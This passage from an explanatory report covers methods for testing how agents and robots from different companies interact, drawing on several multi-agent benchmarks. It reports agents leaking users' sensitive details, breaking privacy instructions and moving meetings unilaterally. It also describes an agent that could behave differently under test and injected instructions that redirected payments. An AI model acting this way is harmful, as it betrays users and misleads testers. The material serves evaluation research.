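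Lanus and colleagues propose the framework and illustrate it with a worked example, but they did not measure how many failures it would find. They also leave open whether tests of the parts can predict the success of the whole group. The framework fits satellites better than robots from rival companies, because a single organisation can test satellites at every level, whereas a robot company can't test the components of its rival's robot.

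*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a later review of ways to validate AI agents, concludes that scores for single agents cannot reveal collective failures. It finds that benchmarks and monitoring provide useful data, but that no method certifies how language-model agents will behave together in open-ended settings. Richard and colleagues would set conditions under which older evidence expires and, like Lanus and colleagues, would gather part of the evidence after deployment.

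*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) extends coverage to the connections between agents. A group of agents can complete its task even if the tests never use some of its tools or some handoffs between agents. The proposed criteria measure how much of the declared set of tools and handoffs the tests have used. This requires a shared design that lists them, which a customer's assistant and a salon's booking agent don't have.

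### Testing the most common and harmful encounters first

A covering array treats all pairs alike, even though some meet far more often than others. Suppose the five makes account for 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the robots in a city, and robots meet at random. The chance that an encounter involves two particular makes is twice the product of their shares, and the chance that it involves two robots of one particular make is the square of that make's share. The two largest makes therefore meet each other in 30% of encounters, and two robots of the largest make meet in 25%. Four of the 15 possible combinations account for 74% of encounters, while the two smallest makes meet each other in 0.5%.

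A tester can multiply each of these frequencies by how bad a failure would be. Suppose the two smallest makes are heavy machines that might injure someone, and an injury is 100 times as bad as an ordinary jam. Their encounter then gets a weight of 0.5 × 100 = 50, while the most common encounter gets 30. The ranking depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If an injury is rated only 50 times as bad as a jam, the weight of 50 falls to 25 and the most common encounter ranks higher.

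The frequencies are uncertain too. Robots don't meet at random if two companies use the same busy street, and a tester may not have access to the companies' logs. A new make also gets almost no weight on its first day, when nobody has tested it with other robots. Lanus and colleagues say that tests of a whole group may have to concentrate on the most critical settings, but they give no formula for choosing them. A tester can run the full covering array once and use the weights only to decide which pairs to run more times.

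### Grouping agents that use the same model

Many companies build their agents on language models from a few developers. If eight assistants and twelve booking agents each use one of three models, a tester could pick one assistant and one booking agent for each model. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 pairings to test instead of 96.

Several experiments show that testing each model only with itself would be unreliable. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw about half the map and had to agree on every move. Each model made 100 attempts with a copy of itself, and each selected mixed pair made at least 50. The score was roughly the share of the route the pair completed.

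A mixed pair usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, but it sometimes scored lower than the weaker model did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, each did better with a copy than with each other. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, apparently because o3 then partly copied its partner's vaguer way of describing the maze. A tester of booking agents should therefore vary which agent speaks first.

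Mixed pairs can also do better than two copies of the same model. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents divided resources that each needed for its own projects. The agents exchanged messages and then bought resources separately, and both got nothing if they asked for more of a resource than existed. Three models made six pairings, which played 720 games of four rounds each. The table gives each pair's joint reward as a percentage of the best possible.

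| Pair | Strong conflict of goals | Mild conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with a copy | 68.2 | 85.6 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a copy | 63.7 | 79.4 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with a copy | 56.8 | 61.2 | 76.1 |
| Sonnet with GPT-5 mini | 79.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen | 74.0 | 77.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 63.8 | 74.1 | 85.1 |

Sonnet and GPT-5 mini did better together than either did with a copy of itself, at every level of conflict. GPT-5 mini and Qwen did so only when the conflict was strong. Under strong conflict, Qwen and Sonnet together beat two copies of Sonnet by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to mean much.

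Other experiments give different results. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, placed teams in a survival game where some tasks need several players to act together. Mixed teams earned more than same-model teams on ordinary tasks but less on the tasks that required coordination. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on the cooperative card game Hanabi. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, though the evidence is preliminary.

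Part of the difference probably comes from what each task requires. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of the same model tend to choose the same action. This helps when they need to match, but hurts when one has to go and the other has to wait, as when two people meet on a narrow pavement. Rival companies that use the same model may create something close to a self-pairing without knowing it.

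One model can also change how all its partners behave. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve ordered pairings in four games, repeating each condition ten times. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves, so testing them only that way would have missed that every pairing with the smallest model collapsed into mutual betrayal.

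The tester therefore needs to run all nine pairings of the three models, including each mixed pair with the roles swapped. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) gives another reason to swap roles, because it found that the seller's model affected negotiated prices much more than the buyer's model did.

Even nine pairings may miss failures caused by the companies' own instructions and tools. These experiments mostly compare models under similar instructions, but two salons can give the same model opposite rules about confirming bookings. To check whether assistants can be grouped by model, the tester can run two that share a model against the same few booking agents. If their results differ widely, the model is a poor basis for grouping.

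### Searching for the worst partner

Adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose two robots pass each other on a path 2 metres wide but get stuck at 80 centimetres. Testing every width in steps of 5 centimetres takes 25 runs. If the tester always tries the middle of the remaining range, about five more runs will find the width at which the robots start to get stuck. This assumes there is only one such width. The robots might also pass on a very narrow path because one does not enter it, and the search could miss that.

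A tester can search for a difficult partner in a similar way. For a booking agent, the tester might build 20 simulated callers that differ in how quickly they answer and how often they ask for confirmation. The callers that need the most turns to make a booking are probably closest to causing a failure, so the tester makes variations of those and tries again. After several rounds, the tester may find a caller that keeps the booking agent talking indefinitely.

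Lanus and colleagues describe a more formal version called optimal learning. The tester runs some initial tests and fits a statistical model that predicts the results of the others. The tester then chooses either a test whose result is very uncertain or one that the model predicts will score highly on whatever the tester is looking for, such as failure. *FLARE* (2026) automates a similar loop for groups of language-model agents, tracking which behaviours and interactions the tests have already reached to guide the search. It found crashes as well as failures specific to such groups, including problems with how they stop. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019) describes software agents that generate tests, and earlier work that used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to test a robot handing objects to a person.

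A search for the worst partner may find one that nobody would sell, such as a robot that parks across the pavement and never moves. Every other robot will fail against it, so testers learn little about any of them. To exclude such partners, the tester can count failures against a simulated partner only if that partner can get past most other robots. Adaptive search also can't measure how common failures are, because it favors encounters that are likely to fail. If 30 of 100 searched encounters fail, the rate on the street could still be far below 30%.

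A search can also keep finding versions of one failure while missing a different failure in other combinations. For simulated tests that take few resources to run, Lanus and colleagues suggest starting with a covering array and adding adaptive tests where results are uncertain or change sharply. In the junction example, the tester would run all 25 rows of the array, then vary those in which the robots took longest to clear the junction.

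## Deciding what counts as a failed encounter

Every way of choosing tests needs an acceptance criterion, a written rule for which outcomes of an encounter count as failures. Two agents are compatible only relative to such a rule. Counting completed tasks isn't enough, because each agent may complete its own task in a way that harms the other, or both may report success after recording different results. The tester should write the criterion before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to set the limits so that one's own agent passes.

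### A criterion for delivery robots

Collision is the easiest failure to define. Under the simplest rule, an encounter fails if a robot makes any contact with the other robot, a person or a wall. A tester who wants to permit light touches has to choose a speed below which contact counts as harmless.

Deadlock is harder to test for, because someone watching two stationary robots can't know whether one of them would have moved a minute later. Testers therefore have to set a time limit and count the encounter as a deadlock when it runs out. The limit should apply to progress towards each robot's destination, not just movement, since two robots can keep backing up and advancing together without getting any closer.

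The time limit can decide the result. The half-minute standoff in Hollywood fails under a 20-second limit and passes under a one-minute limit. One way to set the limit is to time each robot alone on the same stretch of pavement and allow a multiple of that time. If a robot takes 15 seconds alone and the multiple is four, the limit is 60 seconds. The limit has to apply to each robot separately, or the test can miss the long wait of a robot that let the other push through quickly.

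The rule also has to cover human help, since remote operators at companies such as Yandex and Serve sometimes take control of the robots. If the tester ignores these interventions, two robots that get stuck every time they meet can have no recorded failures.

Robots can also get past each other while blocking everyone else, for example if one parks across the pavement while the other squeezes by, so the criterion must also cover bystanders. A complete criterion might be that an encounter fails if a robot touches anything, either robot takes more than four times as long as it does alone, an operator intervenes, or the robots leave too little room for a wheelchair for more than five seconds. These numbers are examples, and a city with crowded pavements might set stricter ones.

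### A criterion for booking agents

A booking can go wrong in more ways, and the tester needs different evidence for each.

| Failure | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| No agreement | The call ends without a booking although an acceptable time was free |
| Double booking | Either calendar holds two appointments at the same time |
| Different records | The two calendars show different times for this appointment |
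| Private details disclosed | The transcript contains something an agent had instructions to keep private |
| A needlessly poor slot | Another free time would have suited both sides better |
| Endless messages | The agents reach a limit, such as 30 turns, without a result |

A call without a booking is not a failure if the salon is full. The tester therefore has to write both calendars and know in advance whether they contain an acceptable time.

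A tester can't tell from the transcript alone whether the two agents' records match. Both agents may confirm "next Friday at six", but then one enters this week's Friday and the other next week's. The tester has to check both calendars afterwards, which is easy in a simulation but difficult when one calendar belongs to a rival's customer.

Some failures also do more harm than others. A customer whose assistant failed to book can try again, but one with the wrong time in her calendar arrives at the salon when she isn't expected. A single pass rate would count both failures the same, so it's better to report each kind separately.

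A needlessly poor slot is the hardest of the six to define, because the tester has to know how good every other slot would have been.

### Scoring three assistants and four slots

Suppose three assistants have to find an hour when Asha, Ben and Chloe can meet. Each assistant sees only its own user's calendar. The table scores how inconvenient it would be for each person to move what they already have in a slot, and zero means the person is free.

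| | 9:00 | 11:00 | 14:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 28 | 3 | 15 |

The best slot is 14:00, with a total cost of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Chloe's 20 at 11:00 is a medical appointment.

In the first transcript, Ben's assistant proposes 11:00, when Ben is free. Asha's assistant calls this a little difficult and Chloe's calls it not ideal, but both accept, and all three record 11:00. This is the worst of the four slots, with a cost of 28, which is 25 more than necessary. A tester who checked only that the three calendars match would mark this as a success.

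In the second transcript, Ben's assistant again proposes 11:00. Chloe's assistant answers that Chloe is seeing her cardiologist then. The others drop 11:00, Asha's assistant suggests 14:00, and everyone accepts. The cost is 3, the lowest possible, but two other people's assistants now have the information about Chloe's cardiologist appointment and could pass it on.

The tester could combine the results into one score by adding a penalty for each private detail revealed to the excess cost. The two transcripts tie if the penalty is 25. The second scores better if the penalty is smaller, and the first scores better if it is larger. The tester can't work out the right penalty from the calendars.

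Separate limits avoid this trade. If the criterion allows an excess cost of up to 5 and forbids an agent from giving the reason its user is busy, both transcripts fail. A third transcript, in which Chloe's assistant says only that 11:00 would be very hard to move and that 14:00 is free, would pass. The agents could have found the best slot without mentioning the cardiologist, although even this exchange lets the others infer that Chloe has something important at 11:00.

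### CalBench: private calendars and a known optimum

CalBench, a benchmark from May 2026, scores language models on this kind of problem at a larger scale. Five agents each manage a private calendar of 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one after another, each involving three of the agents. Some slots hold errands that an agent can move for a penalty. The penalty is the same for every errand in half the games and varies widely in the other half, where the CalBench team contrasts penalties of 1 and 1,000.

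For each meeting, the agents exchange private messages for up to 15 turns. Each participant then separately submits the slot it believes they agreed on, along with any errands it has to move. The meeting succeeds only if all three submit the same slot, so the benchmark can detect when agents appear to agree in their messages but have not.

The yardstick is a solver that sees every calendar and computes the cheapest schedule. An agent team's excess cost is whatever it spends above that. Because no real assistant would have this view, the team also ran four reference protocols, which are fixed programs that exchange numbers or short codes and use no language model:

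- In IMAP, one agent asks the others what every slot would cost them, adds up the answers and picks the cheapest.
- In SD-MAP, one agent proposes slots in order and the others reply only that a slot is possible or impossible.
- DSM-Welfare offers up to 12 slots at a time, and the others give each a score from 0 to 11.
- DSM-Private works the same way but offers at most two slots at a time and stops searching earlier.

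The researchers tested seven models, each in teams of its own copies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.6 Plus. The table compares some of them with the four protocols in the games with varied costs.

| Model or protocol | Average excess cost per game |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.83 |
| IMAP | 20.28 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 44.75 |
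| DSM-Welfare | 167.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 624.39 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,159.17 |
| DSM-Private | 2,495.31 |
| SD-MAP | 4,558.31 |

Nearly all of this is invisible in the agreement rates. SD-MAP booked almost every meeting and had by far the highest cost. Llama booked 94.4% of its meetings. Qwen booked only 91.67% in these games but had a lower excess cost than Claude and DeepSeek. An unbooked meeting may add no moving cost, so a tester should always read the cost alongside the agreement rate.

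IMAP has an excess cost even though its agents reveal all their costs, because it optimises one meeting at a time and never moves a meeting it has already arranged. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than IMAP. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 Mini came from what the messages contained, as the two sent similar numbers per meeting (about 13 for Gemini and 12 for GPT-5.4 Mini). GPT-5.4 Mini used words such as "difficult" for low-cost and high-cost errands alike, as the assistants did in the first transcript above. It moved errands with a cost of at least 100 on 102 occasions, compared with 14 for Gemini. In one game, GPT-5.4 Mini's team incurred a cost of 4,200 when 6 would have been enough.

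Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best schedules, but it often broke a privacy rule in the agents' instructions by stating its exact costs. It sent 712 of the 797 messages in which any model gave a cost as a number. It would rank first if a tester scored only cost, but near the bottom if the tester failed every encounter with a forbidden disclosure.

#### Commitments that did not hold

The researchers searched 504 games and 36,858 messages for recurring problems. In 37 failed meetings, the agents seemed to agree but then submitted different slots. GPT-5.4 Mini's teams accounted for 21 of these, often after going back and forth between several slots without clearly committing to one. Each game had five meetings, so this failure affected only about 1.5% of them, but it could send a customer to the salon on the wrong day.

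Agents also broke commitments they had already made. In 74 cases an agent moved an arranged meeting without coordinating with the other participants, and in 33 of those the agent was Qwen. One of these moves in a Qwen game caused three failures in a row. A test that stops after a single booking can't find this problem, because it has no earlier appointment for an agent to move.

#### Privacy depends on how the tester measures it

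In 18.9% of messages, an agent shared details of a third agent's calendar, such as when that agent was free. This helps with scheduling, but the third agent may not have agreed to it. The team found these messages by matching keywords, so the figure is approximate.

In a separate test, one agent kept asking the others exactly why they were busy, often claiming it needed the reasons to avoid a scheduling deadlock. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed nothing. Gemini 3 Flash gave in 12 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10 times, revealing preparation for a bankruptcy filing and a legal settlement, among other things. One agent declined to share details but mentioned an external journalist in the same message. The team rated 12 of the 22 leaks as highly sensitive. Leaks were more often sensitive when costs varied, perhaps because agents then had to explain why a slot was so hard to move.

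About 0.2% of the 9,628 messages the two Gemini models sent in this test contained a leak. The models played 144 games, so if each leak occurred in a different game, 15% of the games contained one. A customer cares whether the agent disclosed her bankruptcy at any point in the call, so the criterion should count leaks per encounter rather than per message.

CalBench also scores privacy loss by how far the messages shift an agent's beliefs about another's calendar, assuming it starts out thinking each slot is equally likely to be free or busy. In the games with equal costs, IMAP's privacy loss was 4.25. DSM-Private's was only about 0.47, but it failed to book nearly one meeting in ten. Giving up more privacy doesn't always produce better schedules, since DSM-Welfare leaked more than IMAP and its schedules were worse.

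Language models write their messages as free text, so the team had to estimate the shift. It asked the agents how their beliefs had changed, and later had Gemini 3.1 Pro assess the same messages as an outside judge. The judge found about 2.6 times as much accurate leakage as the agents reported. When both reported a change of belief about a slot, they agreed on its direction only 64% of the time. A numerical privacy limit in an acceptance criterion is therefore of little use unless the criterion also specifies who measures the leakage. A list of facts that must not appear in the transcript is cruder but easier to check.

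### MASBench: any slot that everyone can make

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simpler test. In one task, five agents have to agree on a 20-minute meeting within five days. Each agent sees only its own calendar and must not publish all of it. Busy times are fixed, and a slot counts as correct only if all five agents are free for the full 20 minutes. The easier cases have four or five such slots and the harder ones two or three, out of more than 700 possible starting times.

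All correct windows score the same, so MASBench can't detect when agents choose a worse slot than they had to. It counts the length of messages but doesn't score privacy. Asha, Ben and Chloe's problem would not fit into it, because no slot is free for all three. The MASBench score measures whether agents can find a rare opening and recognise it, whereas agents in CalBench can usually make room for a meeting and the difficulty is doing so with little disruption.

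The models often couldn't. The table shows the percentage of the 200 cases that ended in a correct slot.

| Model | Free conversation | With a memory | With a memory and fixed phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1 | 2 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5 | 38 | 63 |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5 | 40 | 63.5 |

The memory tracks each agent's free times and the slots the group has proposed or rejected. In the version with fixed phases, the agents first look for promising parts of the week, then propose slots and finally vote. These are small or older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. Rival companies also can't count on the gains in the last column, since their agents would first need to follow the same phases.

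Chu and colleagues examined 40 failed cases. In 17, the agents never brought up a workable slot. In 15, they misjudged a proposed slot. A tester who recorded only "no agreement" would miss this difference, which matters because the first problem calls for a better search and the second for more careful checking.

In a comparison of two existing frameworks for running groups of agents, two programs evaluated each outcome. One read only the public messages to determine whether the members had agreed, and the other checked the chosen slot against all five calendars. A unanimous agreement on a time when one member was busy counted as a failure. A tester of booking agents can copy this arrangement, because the agents' own reports of success aren't reliable evidence.

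### Whose failure was it?

One of Chu and colleagues' cases shows how two agents can share responsibility for a failure. Five members had a workable slot, from 08:00 to 08:20 on the fourth day. Four voted yes, but the fifth replied only with the day and time. The agent leading the discussion did not count this as a vote and kept listing the slot as pending until the rounds ran out.

The fifth member's developer could argue that repeating the time obviously meant yes. The leader's developer could argue that a bare time might be a question or a new proposal, and that booking without clear consent is worse than failing to book. The problem would have been fixed if the fifth member had said "yes" or if the leader had asked it whether it meant yes. When the same model ran with the voting phase, all five agents marked the slot with a 1 and settled the meeting in the third round.

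A tester can learn more by trying each agent with other partners. If the leader also gets stuck with most other agents, its developer has the stronger reason to change it. If the fifth member confuses most leaders, the fifth member is the one to fix. If both work with every other agent and fail only with each other, they are mismatched, and further testing won't show which one is at fault. The two developers then have to decide who can make the change more easily, or which of the two habits they would like other agents to adopt.

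CalBench's mixed teams suggest that an agent's partners can greatly affect its results. In teams of copies of itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro booked 97.2% of meetings even when costs varied and some appointments were immovable. An agent takes part in about three meetings per game, so at that rate it should complete all of them in roughly nine games out of ten. With other models as partners, it did so in only 50 of 90 games. The two sets of games may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to its partners. But counting all 40 incomplete games as Gemini's failures would clearly be wrong, because a meeting fails if any one of its three participants submits the wrong slot.

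CalBench handles this with ratings like those of chess players. Each model plays in many different teams and earns separate ratings for agreement, cost and privacy, so over many games its rating depends less on who its partners were. This is useful for ranking models, but an average over partners can hide failures between particular pairs of agents, which interaction testing is meant to find. An assistant that works with eleven salons' booking agents and always fails with the twelfth may have an excellent rating, even though its users can't get an appointment at the twelfth salon.

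Speaking order can affect an agent's score. In the mixed games, the agent that spoke first revealed more about its calendar than the others, with an average privacy loss of 4.71 compared with 3.78. The agents' costs hardly differed. An assistant that always starts the conversation might therefore look careless about privacy partly because it speaks first.

### When users want different things

CalBench treats the lowest total cost as the best result for everyone. A reasonable objection is that real users have no such common goal. For example, a salon may want to fill its quiet mornings while a customer wants Friday evening. If a benchmark gives all its agents the same aim, an agent can score well without having to defend its user's interests or deal with a partner that is trying to take advantage.

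CalBench acknowledges part of this, stating that the benchmark assumes truthful reporting and leaves strategic misrepresentation to future work. The reported results also cover only one arrangement, with five agents and three participants per meeting.

The small example shows what that assumption excludes. Suppose Asha's assistant claims that 14:00 has a cost of 12 for her instead of 2. The total cost of 14:00 now appears to be 13, so the group chooses 9:00, which appears to have a total of 11. Asha is free at 9:00, so her cost falls from 2 to 0, while Ben and Chloe's combined cost rises from 1 to 11. The group's total is 8 higher than the optimum, but Asha's assistant has served her better than an honest one would have. Whether it passed depends on whether the tester judges it by Asha's result or the group's.

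Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, builds such a conflict into the test. An assistant receives a meeting request from another agent, and the slots its user likes best are those the other side likes least. At least three slots are free on both calendars. The assistant scores 1 for booking the slot its user likes best and 0 for booking the slot the other side likes best. A second part applies the same idea to price negotiations.

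All four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed nearly every task. In scheduling, they settled below the midpoint on average, and in price negotiations they gave away almost everything. Explicit instructions to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's scheduling score by 0.21 but barely helped GPT-4.1. All four models faced Gemini 3 Flash, so their results can be compared with each other but don't show how they would do against a different opponent.

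This score measures one agent and can't be the acceptance criterion for a pair. If the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, their scores always add up to 1. A rule that both agents must score above 0.5 would then fail every encounter, however well the agents behaved.

Testers can avoid adding up different users' inconvenience by using the Pareto standard, which Hammond and colleagues apply to conflict. An outcome fails this standard if another would have helped somebody and hurt nobody. In the example, 11:00 fails because moving the meeting to 16:00 reduces Asha's inconvenience by 3 and Chloe's by 10 and makes no difference to Ben. The first transcript therefore still fails, even if nobody can say how Asha's inconvenience compares with Chloe's. The other three slots pass, since any change from one to another hurts somebody. This test is weaker than comparing totals, since it accepts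 16:00 even though the total inconvenience is five times that of 14:00.

When the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, no outcome fails this standard, because every change of slot hurts one side. The tester then has to look at how the agents reached the result. Microsoft Research also scores this process by comparing each of the assistant's decisions with what a simple, competent negotiator would have done at that point. Such a negotiator would, for example, check the calendar before answering and ask for the user's favourite slot first. An assistant that accepts the first offer and happens to get a good time scores well on the outcome but badly on the process. The process score depends on how the testers define competent negotiation.

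Microsoft Research notes that pushing hard is sometimes wrong, for example when the other person is a senior executive whose goodwill matters more than the time of the meeting. But it scores each task as a separate encounter and applies the same standard to all counterparties. A customer who has gone to the same hairdresser for ten years may prefer an assistant that takes the second-best slot without arguing. The tester can count that as a success only if the criterion includes what the customer wants from the relationship as well as from the appointment.

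## Building the test environment and deciding how many runs

A tester who has written an acceptance criterion can apply it to encounters in three kinds of environment. In a simulation, a program stands in for the surroundings and usually for the other company's agent. In a closed sandbox, both companies' real agents meet somewhere nobody else uses, such as a mock pavement in a warehouse or a phone line that leads only to dummy calendars. In a supervised public trial, the agents work on real streets or with real customers while people watch and can step in.

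*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends moving through such stages in order, so that failures turn up while their consequences are still small and reversible. If a later stage contradicts an earlier one, the tester should find out why before going further. For example, a simulation may predict that two robots will jam in 2% of encounters, but they then jam in 12 of their first 100 sandbox runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the simulation is probably missing something important.

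### What each environment can show

Once the simulator exists, repeating an encounter takes little time or money. The tester can rerun the same meeting with only the width of the path changed, from 80 centimetres to 85, or let a conversation continue for a hundred turns. Long runs matter because they can reveal problems that sending each agent single questions would miss. For example, two booking agents that start politely may be repeating themselves by the twentieth turn.

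Most of the work comes before the first run, when someone has to build the simulated pavement, pedestrians and salon calendar. Anything the builders leave out can't cause a failure in the test. A simulated robot won't slip on wet leaves if nobody has simulated them, and if a booking agent has only a "book" tool, the test can't show whether it would wrongly choose "cancel" in the real system. Adding detail helps less than one might expect, because someone has to measure or make up a value for each new detail. *Risk Analysis Techniques* points out that a more complex simulation can look more like the real world in general while becoming harder to match to one particular place.

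In a sandbox, developers test with the other company's real agent, so they don't have to guess how it behaves. If two robots get stuck there, the failure involves the actual products, and the two developers can compare logs to find out why. But the rival has to agree to take part, and nobody can speed up a real robot or phone call as they could a simulated one. The warehouse is also more orderly than a street, because the pedestrians are employees who know to walk round a robot.

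Reid and colleagues warn that another company's agent may behave differently in a sandbox than in production, where its incentives are different. A salon's booking agent, for example, might offer its best times to a test caller but not to real ones. Sandbox tests can therefore reveal bad behaviour, even in a single encounter, but they can't rule it out.

A public trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to build into the other two environments, such as a dog lying down between the robots. But it is slow, and the tester can't repeat an encounter exactly. Failures also affect real people, including customers of the rival company who never agreed to a test.

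Supervision can hide the problem the trial is meant to find. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows two robots 60 seconds to pass each other, but stewards separate them after ten, so no encounter can reach the limit. Counting every intervention as a failure prevents a false pass, but the tester still can't tell which robots would have passed each other without help. The stewards could instead wait the full minute unless someone is at risk or needs to get past. Similarly, on a phone line, a staff member who quietly corrects the wrong Friday can hide an error the trial should have recorded.

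### A simulated partner is a guess

A developer that can't get a rival's agent has to build a substitute. The result then depends heavily on what the developer assumes about how the rival built and configured its agent.

In the toy model of two robots at a narrow gap, a cautious robot resolves 82% of attempts with a pushy partner but only 18% with another cautious one. If both robots are cautious but the tester assumes the rival's is pushy, a million simulated runs would give a very precise estimate of 82% when the true rate is 18%.

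The tester can try several guesses about how the unknown robot behaves. If it goes half the time, the result is 50%, and the other two guesses give 18% and 82%. Reporting all three results shows how much depends on the unknown robot, which their average of 50% would hide.

Language-model agents are harder to guess because the tester has no single number to vary. A tester may know which model a salon's agent uses but not the salon's instructions to it, and *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that small changes to an agent's instructions can greatly change how a group of agents behaves. It suggests rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and checking whether the results hold. For example, the tester could write the simulated salon's rule about confirming appointments in ten ways. If the customer's assistant handles nine versions but gets stuck on the tenth, the 90% pass rate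 is a poor guide to how it would do with the real salon, whose wording might be closest to the tenth.

The people who build the substitute may also share habits with the people who built the agent under test. Engineers whose assistant asks one question at a time might write a simulated salon that answers one question at a time. The assistant could then pass every simulated call but get confused when a real salon's agent gives its opening hours, prices and cancellation policy all at once.

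### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents answer for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches a directory, messages businesses, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for the one it chooses. Service agents can reply to customers but can't search for them.

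All the customers and businesses are fictional. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistant doesn't know at first which businesses can provide everything or what they charge, so it has to ask.

An order has value to the customer only if nothing is missing. The customer values a complete order at twice the average price of its items and gains that value minus the price paid. If a dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 for it at a restaurant with the right seating gains $22 − $10 = $12. At a restaurant without that seating, the same purchase loses the customer $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

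The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as smaller open models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

Because the researchers had written all the data, they could calculate the best possible purchases and tell whether a worse result came from poor searching or a poor decision. In one condition, each assistant received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible purchases. In a more realistic condition, the assistants wrote their own searches and worked through pages of ten results. They did less well, but the larger commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

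#### More options, worse purchases

The researchers also varied the number of search results an assistant received, from 3 to 100. Welfare fell with longer lists for every model they compared, even though a longer list gives a shopper more chances to find a good match. In the larger restaurant market, it fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability.

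Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post gives approximate welfare figures. The optimum is about 2,200.

| Model | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The 1,100 figure for GPT-5 comes from the post's chart and fits the 44% fall in the paper, though the post's text gives 1,400.

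The models' ranking depended on a seemingly minor detail of the environment, the length of the list of results. GPT-5 came first with three results and fourth with 100, while GPT-4o rose from last place to second. A tester who had simulated only short lists would have picked the wrong model for a market with long ones.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every business on its list, and its welfare still fell. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads assistants to have more conversations with unsuitable businesses. These conversations add to the text the model has to track and make the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor.

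That can do harm because the assistants mostly didn't wait to compare proposals. In a separate experiment, they chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a salon in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

The simulation also let the researchers test attacks that nobody should try on real customers. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, false reviews or fake instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business.

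All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long lists better. The simulated market also never changes, so assistants can't learn from a bad purchase and restaurants can't lose their reputation. Bansal and colleagues think their marketplace design may partly explain the fall in welfare. Another tester could check this by holding back every proposal until all the businesses have answered. If long lists then did no harm, the order in which proposals arrived would be the likely cause.

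### How much a clean run proves

The same two agents can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a robot's movements and sensor readings are never exactly the same twice. The tester therefore has to estimate how often a pair fails, and one pass provides very little evidence about that rate.

Suppose a pair of agents fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that one run has no failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *N* runs all have no failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A pair that fails one time in ten has about a 35% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

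To find an upper limit on the failure rate, the tester asks which value of *p* would produce *N* clean runs only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 2.996/*N*, or roughly 3/*N*. After 300 runs without a failure, for example, the tester can be 95% confident that the pair fails less than about 1% of the time.

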